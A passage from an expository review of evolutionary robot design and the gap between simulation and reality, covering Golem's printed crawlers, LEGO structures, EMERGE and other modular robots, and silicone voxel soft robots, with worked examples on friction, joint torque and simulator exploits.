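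Lipson and Pollack attribute the lost distance mainly to limbs slipping on the surface, and conclude that their friction model was unrealistic. Slipping is a particular problem for a crawler because it can lose distance on both strokes of its cycle. An idealised crawler has two feet joined by an actuator that extends by d and then contracts by d. Ideally the back foot holds during extension and the front foot during contraction, so the robot advances by d per cycle. If the foot that should hold slides back by a fraction s of each stroke, the robot advances by only (1 − 2s)d. A slip of 31% per stroke would reduce the distance to Arrow's share, and a slip of 36% would reduce it to Pusher's. At 50% the robot would not advance at all.

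If slipping was the main cause, Arrow and Pusher covered most of their simulated distance because of an error in the simulated physics, so both were physics exploits. They were much milder exploits than Sims's twitching swimmers, since both robots still crawled. But both were fully buildable, so the restriction to printable parts had not excluded them.

### What the kit secured and what slow motion secured

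The kit ensured that every evolved body could be manufactured, because the conversion program had a printable shape for each part. No engineer had to reinterpret an evolved design. Lipson and Pollack say the process can make any body composed of their building blocks, though three robots are a small test of that claim. The kit also made the simulator simpler to write, because the researchers only had to look up or measure the properties of one plastic and one kind of joint.

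Requiring bodies to be buildable offered little protection against errors in the simulator's arithmetic. A light bar on a fast actuator is easy to print, but it could have gained energy from errors in Euler's method. The quasi-static solver prevented this by leaving velocity out of the model. It would also have prevented it in Sims's blocks, which nobody had designed for manufacture.

Slow motion also helped the controllers transfer to real motors. Bongard and Lipson (2014) explain in *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience* that networks sometimes adapt their rhythm to the interval at which a simulator updates, and real motors may then respond too slowly. Golem's network advanced from pose to pose and had no simulated clock to adapt to. If a motor was slow, the builders could run the whole sequence more slowly without changing the predicted path.

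The solver might have let a motor lift more than a real one could, because an actuator's entry in the genotype included a range of lengths but no maximum force. The motors of the three built robots were evidently strong enough, perhaps because the bodies were small and light. The solver also moved a robot that tipped over straight from one balanced pose to the next, without the swing and bounce of a real fall. Pollack told HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000) that evolution had also produced rolling and swimming motions. Rolling would have been a harder test of this simplification, but none of the three built robots rolled.

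Neither the kit nor the slow motion corrected errors in the friction model. Under the usual simplified law, a foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds a fixed multiple of the load it carries. The law does not include speed, so a robot that slips when it crawls slowly will not stop slipping if it crawls even more slowly. A crawler also needs friction to move forward, so an error in the friction model directly affects its fitness score.

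### How faithful were the copies?

Lipson and Pollack write that the machines "faithfully reproduced their virtual ancestors' behaviour in reality". Pollack similarly told HPCwire that the robots crawled exactly as they had been bred to do. Arrow and Pusher did move the way they had in simulation, but they didn't travel the same distance. Lipson and Pollack acknowledge this in their 2000 paper, and say that all three machines used the same mechanical and control principles as in simulation. Taylor and Massey were more cautious, concluding that the robots behaved in a qualitatively similar way, with quantitative differences due largely to the simplified simulation.

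The agreement in gait is limited evidence for the simulator, because much of it follows from the controller's design. The network had no sensors, so it issued the same sequence of bar lengths on the table as in simulation, whether or not the robot slipped. As long as the stepper motors followed their commands, the bars would lengthen and shorten in the predicted order. The frame could still have sagged until the wrong bar touched the floor, jammed at a joint or tipped over. None of the three robots did, which supports the simulator's model of the plastic and the joints. But Lipson and Pollack judged the similarity of the movements by eye. They compare measurements only for net distance, not direction, and give one figure per robot without saying how much it varied between trials.

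The sample is also only three robots, which Lipson and Pollack selected from the high-scoring designs without giving the basis for the choice, so the results cannot show what share of evolved designs would have crawled. The robots with higher simulated scores kept a smaller share of those scores, as one would expect if selection favours overestimated designs. However, three robots would fall in this order one time in six even if the shares were unrelated to the scores.

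The results also don't show how well the method would handle more complicated bodies. Lipson and Pollack called the machines and the task fairly simple compared with the work of human engineers, and named the transfer of more complex structures as a main problem for future work. *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (2024) lists their robots among the rigid, jointed designs, and describes automatically designed robots in general as still primitive, with very simple body plans.

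The researchers planned to add sensors next. Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, told HPCwire that making an evolved body was "an amazing feat", but that it was not at all clear how to design and manufacture its sensors. Sensors could let a robot detect a slipping foot and respond. They would also make transfer from simulation to reality harder, because the motor commands would then depend on contact with the floor. An error in the friction model could change the robot's gait as well as the distance it travelled.

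## What do ready-made bricks and modules guarantee?

*Computer Evolution of Buildable Objects* (Funes and Pollack, 1997) describes evolved designs that Jordan Pollack's laboratory built out of LEGO three years before Golem's robots. The structures did not move, and anyone could buy the parts. But a bridge made of the right bricks can still collapse, so Pablo Funes and Pollack also needed a way to predict whether a design would break.

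### Bricks that had to carry a load

A joint between LEGO bricks usually fails when a load tips one brick off the other, not when it pulls them straight apart. Funes and Pollack therefore described each joint's strength with a single number, K, the largest torque (turning force) it could resist, and estimated K from real bricks. A joint with two studs is much more than twice as strong as a joint with one, because the second stud adds grip and also lengthens the lever arm through which the grip acts.

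A weight W at a horizontal distance d from a joint exerts a torque of Wd on it, so a joint that can withstand a torque of K can carry at most K/d. Breakage can therefore be checked as a network flow problem. Each brick is a junction, each joint is a pipe with a capacity of K/d, and the ground is the drain. The structure passes if the whole weight can flow from the loaded brick to the ground without exceeding any pipe's capacity. Standard algorithms can calculate the largest possible flow.

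Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loaded brick has two routes to the ground, each with one joint. Joint A can resist 0.2 newton metres of torque and is 0.1 metres to the side of the load, so it can carry 2 newtons. Joint B can resist 0.1 newton metres and is 0.2 metres away, so it can carry 0.5 newtons. Together they can carry 2.5 newtons, the weight of about 250 grams, so the program accepts a load of 2.2 newtons. If the designer lowers both strengths by 20% as a safety margin, the limit drops to 2 newtons and the program rejects the same structure.

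Every brick also has its own weight, and the same joints must support all these weights. Funes and Pollack assigned the weights one at a time, reducing the remaining strength of each joint as they went. This method can reject a sound structure, because an early weight may use up a joint that is needed for a later one. If it places every weight, there is at least one way to share the load without overloading a joint. A real structure may share it differently, depending on how stiff each joint is, so the method assumes that an overloaded joint gives a little and passes some load to its neighbours before it comes apart. Low estimates of joint strength make this assumption safer.

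Funes and Pollack built several of the evolved designs, including a bridge and a crane arm, and they held. Static structures like these are easy to simulate because they have no controller and no feet that have to grip, and Funes and Pollack had to model only one kind of failure. Brick joints are harder to predict once a robot moves. In work by Nehme and colleagues, AI coding agents designed brick robots whose joints pulled apart on the real course.

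### A tree of motors

In *An evolution friendly modular architecture to produce feasible robots*, Faiña, Bellas and colleagues (2015) describe a later system that evolved moving robots from a hinge joint, a controller block and LEGO bricks. They regard such robots as proofs of concept, because most take a lot of work to build and LEGO is unsuitable for industry. They propose evolving robots from motorised modules instead.

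Programs usually store a modular robot as a tree. The root is a starting module, and each branch records which module comes next, which face of its parent it joins and which way round it sits. Each module also has control parameters. In the simplest controllers, the joint follows a sine wave,

θ(t) = A sin(ωt + φ),

where θ is the joint angle at time t, A the size of the swing, ω its angular frequency and φ its phase, which sets the timing relative to the other joints. Evolution can change the tree, the control parameters or both.

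*EMERGE Modular Robot* (Moreno and Faiña, 2021) describes EMERGE, a platform whose connectors force the body to be a tree. Each motorised module has one male face and three female ones, and the base has eight female faces, so every module attaches to exactly one parent. The first module has eight possible places. Each new module covers one free face and adds three, so the second has ten places and the third has twelve. *A Modular Robot Architecture Capable of Learning to Move* (Moreno Garcia, 2019) describes an earlier version in which a module could attach to its parent in four orientations, which gives 32 ways to add the first module and 40 ways to add the second.

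Modules guarantee that the parts exist and will join, but not that a particular arrangement of them will fit together, because two branches of a tree of modules can occupy the same space. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) generated random trees of two to five modules and discarded the roughly 30% that collided with themselves in their neutral pose. Faiña, Bellas and colleagues write that modules guarantee that every solution is feasible, which is too strong unless the program also checks the geometry.

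A robot that can be built is not necessarily useful. In *From Virtual Creatures to Feasible Robots*, Faiña, Souto and colleagues evolved walkers from four types of motorised module, including sliding, telescopic and rotating ones. On a flat floor, most of the robots dragged their base or other modules along. The researchers wanted robots for less perfect surfaces, so they changed the simulated environment rather than banning bodies that dragged. On five uneven floors, the robots lifted the base at least some of the time, and one turned its base like a wheel. When the robots also had to carry a loose payload, the base usually stayed fairly level.

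The limits of the real motors did influence some of these designs. In a separate painting task, evolved arms grew two opposing branches, which balanced each other so that a rotating module with limited torque could turn them. But the researchers had built only a few modules, so they could assemble only simple bodies, some slightly altered. They report that all of these worked, but do not compare their distances or gaits with the simulation.

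### Why one mutation changes so much

Faiña, Bellas and colleagues point out that larger blocks make evolution coarser, so adding or deleting one changes the robot's behaviour more. A modular system has to add a whole module, with its motor and casing, whereas Golem could add a small dangling bar that barely affected how the robot moved.

EMERGE's published measurements show how much. A motorised module weighs 196 grams and is 78 millimetres long. A limb of n modules sticking out horizontally has a weight of nmg and a length of nL, where m is the mass of a module, L its length and g the strength of gravity. Its centre of mass is halfway along, so the torque on the connector at its root is

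T = n²mgL/2.

The load on the connector is 0.67 newton metres with three modules and 1.20 with four, and the connector can hold 1.2 when nothing is moving. A single mutation that adds a fourth module therefore raises the load by 78% and brings a fairly secure limb to the point of falling off. Moreno and Faiña accordingly list three as the number of modules that can stick out this way.

The extra module also disturbs the gait. A robot with a new leg may score badly until the other joints change their timing, even if the leg would eventually help. Faiña, Bellas and colleagues call such a search space deceptive, because the steps that improve the score at first may lead away from the best designs. The evolutionary program used for EMERGE is meant to protect new modules. It forces robots to grow, then tests several changes to the body and ten variants of the controller, and only then prunes modules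 that do not contribute. These phases repeat until the run ends.

Another approach is to let one mutation make a coordinated change. In *Evolution of Generative Design Systems for Modular Physical Robots* (2001), Hornby, Lipson and Pollack evolved sets of rewriting rules, known as Lindenmayer systems, that produce a body. In their 2003 paper, *Generative Representations for the Automated Design of Modular Physical Robots*, the stored design is a program that compiles into assembly instructions. If the program uses the same routine for every leg, one mutation can lengthen all the legs, whereas a plain tree would need a separate mutation for each.

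*Generative Representations for Automated Design of Robots*, a NASA summary of the method, reports that robots evolved with reusable instructions walked, rolled or slid, and that their structures were more regular and complex than those of robots evolved without them. The researchers built some of these robots, which supports the claim that the bodies were buildable. The summary gives no measured distances, so it doesn't show whether performance transferred from simulation to the physical robots.

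### Changing the module itself

Designers choose how many connection faces a module has, and the number affects what evolution finds. Faiña, Bellas and colleagues favoured many faces, to give mutations more ways to alter a robot. *The impact of module morphologies on modular robots* (2017) tested this choice by varying the number and position of faces on an early EMERGE module and evolving robots for locomotion. In simulation, robots whose modules had only two available faces performed better than those whose modules had more.

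Evolution probably had too few trials to find the best robot that modules with four faces can form. Two of those faces can be left empty, so if the extra faces add no weight, the larger design space contains every body in the smaller one, and its best robot must be at least as good. A restriction can therefore improve the robot that a search returns even when it removes good designs, at least for simple locomotion. The researchers transferred the evolved robots to real modules to check the simulated results.

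Module length also affects how well evolved robots move. *Using Evolution to Design Modular Robots* (2020) reports experiments in which researchers lengthened the EMERGE module, changed the shape of the starting base, and evolved robots for each version, as well as from mixtures of lengths. With longer modules, the best robots used fewer modules and fewer connections per module, but large increases in length made locomotion worse. One possible reason is that a longer module puts more torque on the joint that lifts it.

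Very few of the best robots were symmetrical. The researchers attribute this to the robots' tendency to roll, since a robot that keeps turning over benefits less from matching left and right legs.

### Thirty EMERGE robots

Moreno and Faiña ran evolution 30 times and built the best robot from each run, a much larger test than Golem's three robots. Each run used 25,000 simulated trials. Every joint swung 90 degrees to either side about once every six seconds, and evolution chose only the body and the joints' phases. Even with ready-made modules, a robot could gain distance by toppling or lurching out of its starting pose, as Sims's falling towers had, so the program ignored the first six seconds of each 38-second trial.

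Magnets hold the modules together, so a person can assemble them without tools. The median robot had nine modules, including the base, and the median assembly time was 191 seconds. Assembly needed some care, because the modules look alike and one placed the wrong way round swings in the opposite direction. A camera program compared each module with the simulated design and showed in colour whether its position was correct.

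All 30 robots could be built, but they did not travel as far as in simulation. Moreno and Faiña tested each one five times and give reasons for the shortest distances:

| Result on the real floor | Robots |
|---|---|
| Travelled 0.8 metres or more | 19 |
| Less, because a connection came apart | 6 |
| Less, because the robot circled back towards its start | 3 |
| Less, because it had too little grip | 2 |

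The median of the best evolved scores was about 2.27 metres. On the real floor, the robots travelled about half that distance, with the middle half of a robot's trials falling between 1.11 and 1.17 metres on average. Moreno and Faiña attribute the general loss to differences in friction, module shape and magnet strength.

Some of the loss appeared in simulation, before anyone built a robot. The simulator was deterministic, so each evolved score described one exact sequence of events, and evolution selected bodies that did well under those exact conditions. Moreno and Faiña then retested the same robots in simulation with random errors of about half a degree in the motor commands. The middle half of the trials ran from 1.50 to 1.98 metres on average, a range with a midpoint of 1.74 metres. Nearly half of the drop from 2.27 to about 1.14 metres therefore appeared in simulation, though this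 estimate is rough because it mixes medians with averages. Golem's simulator added noise during evolution, but here it was added only afterwards.

The small test area may also have hidden how far the best real robots could travel, though it cannot explain why others fell apart or failed to move. The camera could track a space of about 2 by 1 metres, with a diagonal of 2.24 metres, so a robot that matched the median simulated score would have left the picture. Moreno and Faiña had to find suitable starting positions and repeat trials until they had five valid ones per robot.

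### A joint weaker than its motor

Six of the 11 shortest distances came from broken connections. The module's motor can produce 1.8 newton metres of torque, but its connector holds only 1.2, and less when it vibrates. A motor can therefore pull its own robot apart, which helps to explain the breaks. Moreno and Faiña chose magnets partly so that the connection would give way before the module was damaged, and no module was damaged in about 300 real trials.

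The simulator modelled this weakness by breaking a connection if the torque stayed above 1 newton metre for more than seven consecutive checks. Each break multiplied the robot's score by 0.8, so a robot gained from losing a module only if it then travelled more than 25% further. Evolution mostly produced robots that kept their modules, and the median winner lost none in its original trial. But connections broke more often in the real trials, and most often in the simulated trials with noise. The winners were operating so close to the torque limit that small disturbances pushed some of them over it.

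Modelling the weak joint also cut the distance robots travelled in simulation by about 40%, but a search without it would have returned robots that fell apart. In simulations with a limit of 1.7 newton metres and a more lenient rule for breaking, the median score rose to 3.78 metres. Robots moved more violently, and some rolled their whole base.

Yu and colleagues chose strong joints over quick assembly. Each module is a minimal robot, with two 24-centimetre links and a central ball that holds a motor, a battery and electronics. One module can roll, turn and jump by itself, and several can be bolted together into a legged robot, which the researchers call a metamachine. The joints withstand 150 newton metres, more than 12 times the motor's peak torque of 12 newton metres, so the robot's own motors cannot tear it apart. Rebuilding a robot requires a screwdriver and takes longer than snapping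 magnets together.

Even a single kind of module allows a very large number of designs. Each module has 18 docks, and any two docks can join in three orientations, which gives 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 combinations for two modules. Yu and colleagues exclude combinations in which the links would collide and count mirror pairs once, because the modules are identical, which leaves 435 distinct bodies. They estimate the number for N modules as 864^(N−1)/N, or about a hundred billion for five.

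Yu and colleagues searched this design space with Bayesian optimisation, not evolution. A neural network compressed each body into eight numbers, and the search used a running statistical estimate of the scores to choose which body to test next. Reinforcement learning trained a new controller for every candidate. They built three of the resulting designs, which had three, four and five modules, and a fourth robot that they had designed by hand.

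All four robots learned to walk on a simulated flat floor, then walked outdoors without further training on surfaces including grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots. Their gaits worked better on some surfaces than on others. The three-module robot pushed loose sand away with its tail before it got up to speed, and it sometimes flipped over on slippery leaves, after which a separate controller turned it upright. On a flat surface, the three searched designs had the same order of speed as in simulation, whereas Golem's uncorrected distances had come out in reverse order. With only three robots, the matching order could be due to chance, and it does not show that the speeds themselves agreed.

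The strong joints are only part of the explanation. The controllers used sensors, whereas EMERGE's robots repeated fixed sine waves. Yu and colleagues also varied friction and mass during training, imitated the delay of the wireless link and limited the simulated torque to what the real motor could deliver at each speed. And they did not reward speed without limit. The main term in the score for walking was

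exp(−(0.6 − v)²/0.15),

where v is the forward speed in metres per second. It is 1 at 0.6 metres per second and almost zero at 3. A body that skidded along impossibly fast because of a simulator error would therefore have gained nothing from this term. This safeguard would work for bodies of any kind, whether or not they consisted of modules.

### What measuring a module removes

When every body contains the same module, researchers can weigh it, test its motor and measure its joint once, then use the results for every design. This corrects the simulated scores of the whole design space at a cost that does not grow with the number of bodies. It works only if the simulator uses the measurements, and some of the remaining errors arise between modules or between the robot and the floor:

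| Property | What the measurement settles | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength | The largest torque, and how it falls with speed | Late commands, or a battery running low |
| Mass | The weight of each module and where it lies | Cables and parts added later |
| Joint range | How far each joint can turn | Two limbs colliding within that range |
| Connector | The load at which it separates at rest | Vibration, uneven magnets, partial disconnection |
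| Ground contact | The material and shape of the foot | A different floor, wear, or stick-slip (switching between gripping and sliding) |

The EMERGE trials follow this division fairly closely. Moreno and Faiña do not attribute the poorest distances to a wrong mass, a weak motor or a joint that could not turn far enough. Motor speed was not a problem either, since the sine wave never required more than 15 revolutions per minute and the motor can reach 97 without a load. But because the computer was also tracking the robots, it could send commands only ten times a second instead of 20, which made the motors vibrate. Moreno and Faiña smoothed the motion by limiting the motors to 25 revolutions per minute.

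Friction is harder to determine by measuring the module, because it depends on two surfaces. Yu and colleagues glued soft plastic socks to the tips of the links, partly to improve their grip on smooth indoor floors. The socks fix one surface, but the other may still vary, for example if the robot walks onto wet leaves. Moreno Garcia had concluded from earlier tests with EMERGE that differences between simulation and reality made robots behave very differently.

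Even modular robots that do not have to walk perform differently in reality than in simulation. *Holistic Optimization of Modular Robots* (2025) compares simulated and real cycle times, the time a robot needs to complete its task once, for ten optimised designs. Seven took longer in reality, one of them more than twice as long, and three were about 22% faster. The procedure also included a step for moving the robot's base or changing its path if the real robot hit something, which a scan of the workspace and a known set of parts could not rule out.

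### Reuse against variety

*Reusability vs Morphological Space in Physical Robot Evolution* (2020) describes the main trade-off of modules, which are reusable and quick to rearrange but allow a smaller range of bodies. Moreno and Faiña later compared modules with other ways of building evolved robots. At one extreme, robots that change the length of their own limbs can try a new body without any assembly, but they always have the same number of legs in the same places. Custom printed parts, at the other extreme, allow many more shapes but usually can't be reused in the next robot.

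At the median rate for EMERGE, a person could assemble 30 robots in about an hour and a half, while printing 30 bodies at the average time for Golem's three robots would take about three weeks of continuous printing. The modules also take time to make, but only once. Each takes half an hour and costs about €100 with the faster motor, so the eight motorised modules in a median robot take four hours to make and cost about €800.

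Reuse also depends on how the parts can be separated. In one system, a robot arm glues ready-made cubes together, but a person has to separate them and remove the glue. An arm has assembled and dismantled an earlier version of EMERGE without help, although Moreno Garcia found that the magnets that make assembly easy also hinder separation. The arm separated modules by pushing a sharp point between their connectors or by pivoting one module around an edge of its connector.

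Some designs combine reusable and custom parts. Researchers have put ready-made motors and sensors into an evolved printed frame, which allows a wider range of shapes but brings back the printing time and leaves a frame that fits only one robot. The legged modules of Yu and colleagues would allow a smaller compromise, because all the machinery is inside the central ball and the links are plain printed parts. A builder could swap in links of other shapes and keep the expensive components. Yu and colleagues suggest optimising the links along with the rest of the body, but warn that some shapes would stop a module from moving by itself, so it could not return if it broke off.

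## Do soft robots evolved on a voxel lattice work outside the simulator?

A voxel robot is a body of soft cubes joined face to face, some of which swell and shrink to make it move. Like a kit of modules, the lattice limits evolution to copies of a few standard parts. Kriegman (2020) writes in *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* that this steers evolution towards regular, buildable structures and makes the design space easier for people to think about. But unlike a motorised module, which exists before anyone simulates it, a simulated voxel can have any properties its programmer chooses, so a builder has to find a real cube that behaves like it.

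### How a simulator represents a soft cube

Each cell of the lattice is empty, passive or active. Voxelyze, a physics engine used to simulate several of the robots that researchers have built, models each filled cell as a point mass connected to each of its neighbours by an elastic beam. The beams resist stretching, bending and twisting. Their resting lengths stay constant around a passive cell, but the program rhythmically lengthens and shortens them around an active cell, so the beams push and pull on the points and change the body's shape.

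For stretching alone, a beam acts like a spring. If its current length is ℓ and its resting length L, it pulls with a force of

F = k(ℓ − L), where k = Ea.

Here a is the width of a cell and E is the stiffness (modulus of elasticity) of its material. When the program makes L longer than ℓ, the force becomes negative and the beam pushes. The formula doesn't model a pump or muscle, so it sets no upper limit on the force.

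In *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*, Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues built robots out of silicone cubes. Their simulation settings show how large the force can become. The simulated cells were 1 cm wide with a stiffness of 10 megapascals, which gives a spring constant k of 100,000 newtons per metre. An active cell swelled by 90% in volume, which lengthens each side by 24%, or 2.4 mm. A cell held at its original length would therefore push with about 240 newtons. The real cubes contained air at 6 kilopascals, which pushes on a face 1.5 cm square with only 1.35 newtons. The excess force in simulation hardly matters for a robot that weighs a few grams and moves only itself, but a search over larger bodies could exploit it by making one cell lift many others.

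The choice of material also affects how long the simulation takes. A cell of density ρ has a mass of ρa³, so on a spring of stiffness Ea it vibrates at an angular frequency of √(E/ρ)/a. The time step has to be short compared with the period of this vibration, so the longest usable step is proportional to a√(ρ/E). A soft, dense material therefore takes less computation to simulate than a stiff, light one. In *A soft robot that adapts to environments through shape change*, Shah, Powers and colleagues (2020) started with a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, typical of silicone, and ended with 3,000 after adjusting the density and stiffness to make the simulation faster and more stable, while checking that the motion still looked realistic.

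### Cells that match no material

Researchers who do not plan to build their robots can depart much further from real materials. In *On the Impact of Body Material Properties on Neuroevolution for Embodied Agents*, Medvet, Nadizar and Pigozzi (2022) studied how material properties affect the evolution of controllers, which did not require a buildable voxel. They used a two-dimensional simulator in which a voxel is a square three metres wide, with a one-kilogram block at each corner and springs between the blocks. A sheet of silicone with that area and weight would be less than half a millimetre thick. The default friction setting is 10, while Shah and colleagues measured coefficients between 0.38 and 0.70 for their robot's feet on acrylic and wood. Medvet and colleagues warn that a mismatch between simulated and real materials could make a built robot perform worse.

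*Evolution Gym* (2022), a benchmark for comparing soft-robot design algorithms, also uses a lattice without requiring that the robots be buildable. Each cell can be empty, rigid, soft, or a horizontal or vertical actuator. A 5 × 5 grid can therefore be filled in 5²⁵ ways, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, although many of these fall into separate pieces. *Evolution Gym* gives three reasons for using voxels: one format can describe many kinds of robot, a few cell types produce a wide variety of bodies, and a simple spring model is fast enough to train a robot in minutes. The paper does not list ease of construction as a reason. An inflated rubber cube bulges in every direction, so building a horizontal actuator would require fibres, bellows or some other part that the benchmark leaves out.

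In 2011 Jonathan Hiller and Hod Lipson reported robots and structures whose lattice corresponded to real materials. They evolved the shape of several beams fixed at one end and the arrangement of hard and soft material inside them. The built beams had the intended structure, and their passive movement matched the simulation. They also evolved soft robots with active cells and built one, but as Kriegman and colleagues point out, it moved only inside a pressure and vacuum chamber.

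A material that swells when the surrounding pressure falls has an advantage in a lattice because no tube or wire has to reach each cell. But the robot cannot leave the pressure chamber, and the chamber gives every cell the same signal. Pockets of gas would all swell together when the pressure fell, whereas Cheney and colleagues' simulated robots had two active materials that swelled at opposite times. Building those robots would require a second material that shrinks when the pressure falls, or a separate air supply.

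### A silicone kit

Kriegman and colleagues supplied the air through tubes. In their first attempt, in 2019, they used hollow silicone cubes 3 cm wide to try to reproduce a robot that had evolved to change shape after losing part of its body. The robot was too heavy for its thin walls to support, so they placed it on a small petri dish. It changed shape as the simulation had predicted, but it pulsed in place instead of travelling because all the active cubes shared one air supply and inflated symmetrically.

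For the later kit they halved the width of the cubes but kept the walls 1 mm thick, which cut each cube's weight from 4.3 grams to 1.2. They poured silicone into a mould like an ice-cube tray and turned it slowly on a machine to coat the walls. They glued the open cubes together in layers, punched holes between neighbouring active cubes to let air through, and closed each layer with a silicone sheet. Then they attached the tubes, inflated the layers under water and sealed any leaks that produced bubbles.

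The kit's manufacturing rule requires every connected group of active cubes to include at least one on the surface, where a tube can reach it. The rule excludes nothing on the 2 × 2 × 2 lattice the researchers used, because all eight cells are on the surface. On the 10 × 10 × 10 lattice of Cheney and colleagues, 512 of the 1,000 cells are inside, and the rule would exclude any design with a connected group of active cubes entirely among them.

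Each of the eight cells has three options, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible configurations. Kriegman and colleagues simulated all of them in 58 hours of processor time, about 32 seconds each, so they did not need an evolutionary algorithm. Simulating every configuration also ensured that they found the highest simulated score, which an evolutionary search does not guarantee. There are fewer than 6,561 distinct robots because the same body facing four different ways counts as four configurations.

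Each simulated robot settled for a quarter of a second and then inflated its active cells 15 times at four cycles per second. Its score was the straight-line distance between the starting and final positions of its centre of mass, in whatever direction it went. The simulated and real cubes differed in several respects:

| Property | Simulated cube | Silicone cube |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 cm | 1.5 cm |
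| Interior | Elastic beams | Air inside walls 1 mm thick |
| Stiffness | 10 megapascals | Typically 0.1 to 0.6 megapascals for silicone |
| Cause of swelling | Longer resting lengths | Air pumped in at 6 kilopascals |
| Floor | Friction coefficients of 1 (gripping) and 0.5 (sliding) | A surface dusted with cornstarch |

The real cubes could also shrink when a pump drew air out, but their walls buckled into complicated shapes that the beam model could not easily reproduce. Inflation produced a roughly spherical bulge in both the real cubes and the model. The researchers therefore limited the active cells to expansion, although buildability did not require this, since the silicone survived compression. Excluding a real movement that the simulator predicts badly is the most direct way for a restriction to reduce the error in the scores.

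Kriegman and colleagues built 108 configurations, including the 100 with the highest simulated scores. They write that this was an order of magnitude more designs than any other method had transferred from simulation to reality. That count includes every structure they built, but they tested only nine of the robots for movement. They call the other 99 "sketches", which let a designer judge properties such as stability without a full test. Moreno and Faiña later tested more robots for movement, using 30 modular robots, although their trials involved fewer bodies than Kriegman and colleagues built.

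The materials and tools for fifty robots of eight cubes each cost $622, or about $12 per robot, before labour. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026), which uses simulated voxel robots, gives the prohibitive cost of fabrication as its reason for not building any. Any prohibitive cost must come from labour or from larger bodies with more tubes.

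### The right ranking and the wrong direction

Before the tests, Kriegman and colleagues thought the reality gap might be wider for soft robots than for rigid ones, because soft bodies are harder to simulate. They thought it might instead be narrower because a soft foot adapts to the ground by itself, so the simulator may not have to model the shape of the contact exactly.

Each of the nine robots ran three times on the cornstarch. Seven of the designs filled the whole cube with a mixture of active and passive cells. The other two had a flat 2 × 2 body with a single cube attached as a limb. One had an active limb, and the other had a passive limb and a body that produced the movement. These two travelled furthest of the nine, both in simulation and in reality.

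If the real ranking had been random, the top two would have had a 1 in 36 chance of matching. But the ranking was fairly easy to get right. A full cube has a flat underside and can only pulse in place if its cells inflate symmetrically, while a body with a limb on one side is lopsided enough to crawl. The real and simulated robots also moved less alike than their distances suggested. Kriegman and colleagues compared 90 real inflations with 23 simulated ones, so a real robot that matched its simulated distance covered only about a quarter as much ground per inflation.

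Both of the best robots moved in the opposite direction from their simulated versions. The simulated robot with the active limb pushed itself away from the limb, but the silicone version used the limb to pull itself along. The robot with the active body also pushed in simulation and pulled in reality. The reversal did not affect the score, which did not depend on direction. If the score had rewarded progress towards a target, a robot that was supposed to advance by a distance d but retreated by d would have had an error of 2d.

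### Why new friction values did not help

Kriegman and colleagues suspect the friction model. Voxelyze uses the usual simplified law, named after Coulomb, which limits the grip to μN, where N is the load on the contact and μ a constant for the two surfaces. The area of contact has no effect. Real surfaces can also stick to each other or interlock, and this part of the grip grows with the area. The simplest formula that includes both effects is

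G = μN + τA,

where G is the greatest grip, A the contact area and τ the interfacial shear strength, the sideways force per unit of area needed to break the bond.

Carmel Majidi and colleagues found in 2013 that shear strength, τ, can determine which way a soft robot crawls. When their robot undulated on a surface with low shear strength, its bulging section held at a small point of contact and pulled the flat section along. On a surface with high shear strength, the flat section held and the bulging section slid towards it.

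An example with invented loads shows why changing μ may not reproduce such a reversal. A bulging cube presses on the floor with 0.04 newtons over 0.2 square centimetres, and the flat part of the robot presses with 0.02 newtons over 2.2 square centimetres. Together they weigh about 6 grams, as much as five silicone cubes. With μ = 0.5 and no adhesion (τ = 0), the bulge can resist 0.02 newtons and the flat part 0.01, so the bulge holds and the flat part slides. Doubling μ doubles both forces, so the bulge still holds. But if τ exceeds 50 pascals, less than a hundredth of the air pressure in the cubes, the flat part grips harder and the robot goes the other way. A heavier robot would need a higher τ to reverse, so small, light robots are especially sensitive to adhesion.

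Kriegman and colleagues searched a grid of simulator settings, including the coefficients for gripping and sliding. The full simulation has more contacts than this example and includes momentum, so the coefficients could have affected some headings. No pair of values gave the correct heading for all nine robots.

They then considered whether the simulated contact was too coarse, since a voxel touches the floor as a single unit while a silicone cube bulges. They replaced each voxel with a block of 3 × 3 × 3 smaller ones, so a five-cube robot now had 135 voxels, and lengthened the beams from the central voxel to the middle of each face to make the block bulge outward in a rounded shape. They repeated the search, and again no friction values worked for all nine.

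This makes it less likely that the coefficients or the resolution were at fault, but it does not prove that adhesion was the cause, because the researchers did not test a simulator with an area term. Besides friction, the drive frequency can reverse a soft robot's direction. *Scalable Simulation and Demonstration of Jumping Piezoelectric 2-D Soft Robots* (2022) describes a thin robot that inched forwards at low frequencies and backwards at about 8 Hz with the same sequence of voltages, as its simulation had predicted. Frequency is a less likely explanation for the silicone robots, since Kriegman and colleagues describe the simulated motion at 4 Hz as quasi-static.

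All 6,561 bodies used one kind of cube and one simple rhythm, both of which the kit could supply. Restricting the designs this way did not make the simulated direction of travel reliable, because every body still had to crawl on a floor. Kriegman and colleagues planned to add noise to the simulation and to look for real surfaces on which the robots would behave more like the simulated ones. The cornstarch was already a step toward such a surface, since it reduced the friction.

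### A voxel model of a robot without voxels

Shah and colleagues simulated a robot as voxels in Voxelyze but built it as a fabric and silicone tube with an inflatable core, eight bladders on the outside and a foot at each end. Inflating the core turned the robot from a flat sheet into a cylinder. A search program varied the core's pressure, the robot's orientation on a slope and the timing of its bladders, and kept each change that made the robot travel further.

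The program's best design for flat ground was a cylinder that rolled. On a slope, the best design was half inflated and shuffled uphill at an angle, covering 0.042 body lengths per second. The built robot rolled, but it only rocked in place when the researchers tried the shuffle. They went back to an inchworm gait they had designed by hand, which let the flattened robot climb slopes of up to 14 degrees.

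The physical robot could both roll and inch, but much more slowly than in simulation. With the hand-designed controllers, the simulated robot rolled at 0.203 body lengths per second and inched at 0.093 on flat ground, while the physical robot rolled at 0.05 and inched at 0.01. The comparison is loose because the real bladders inflated at different rates, and a person had to operate them with uneven timing.

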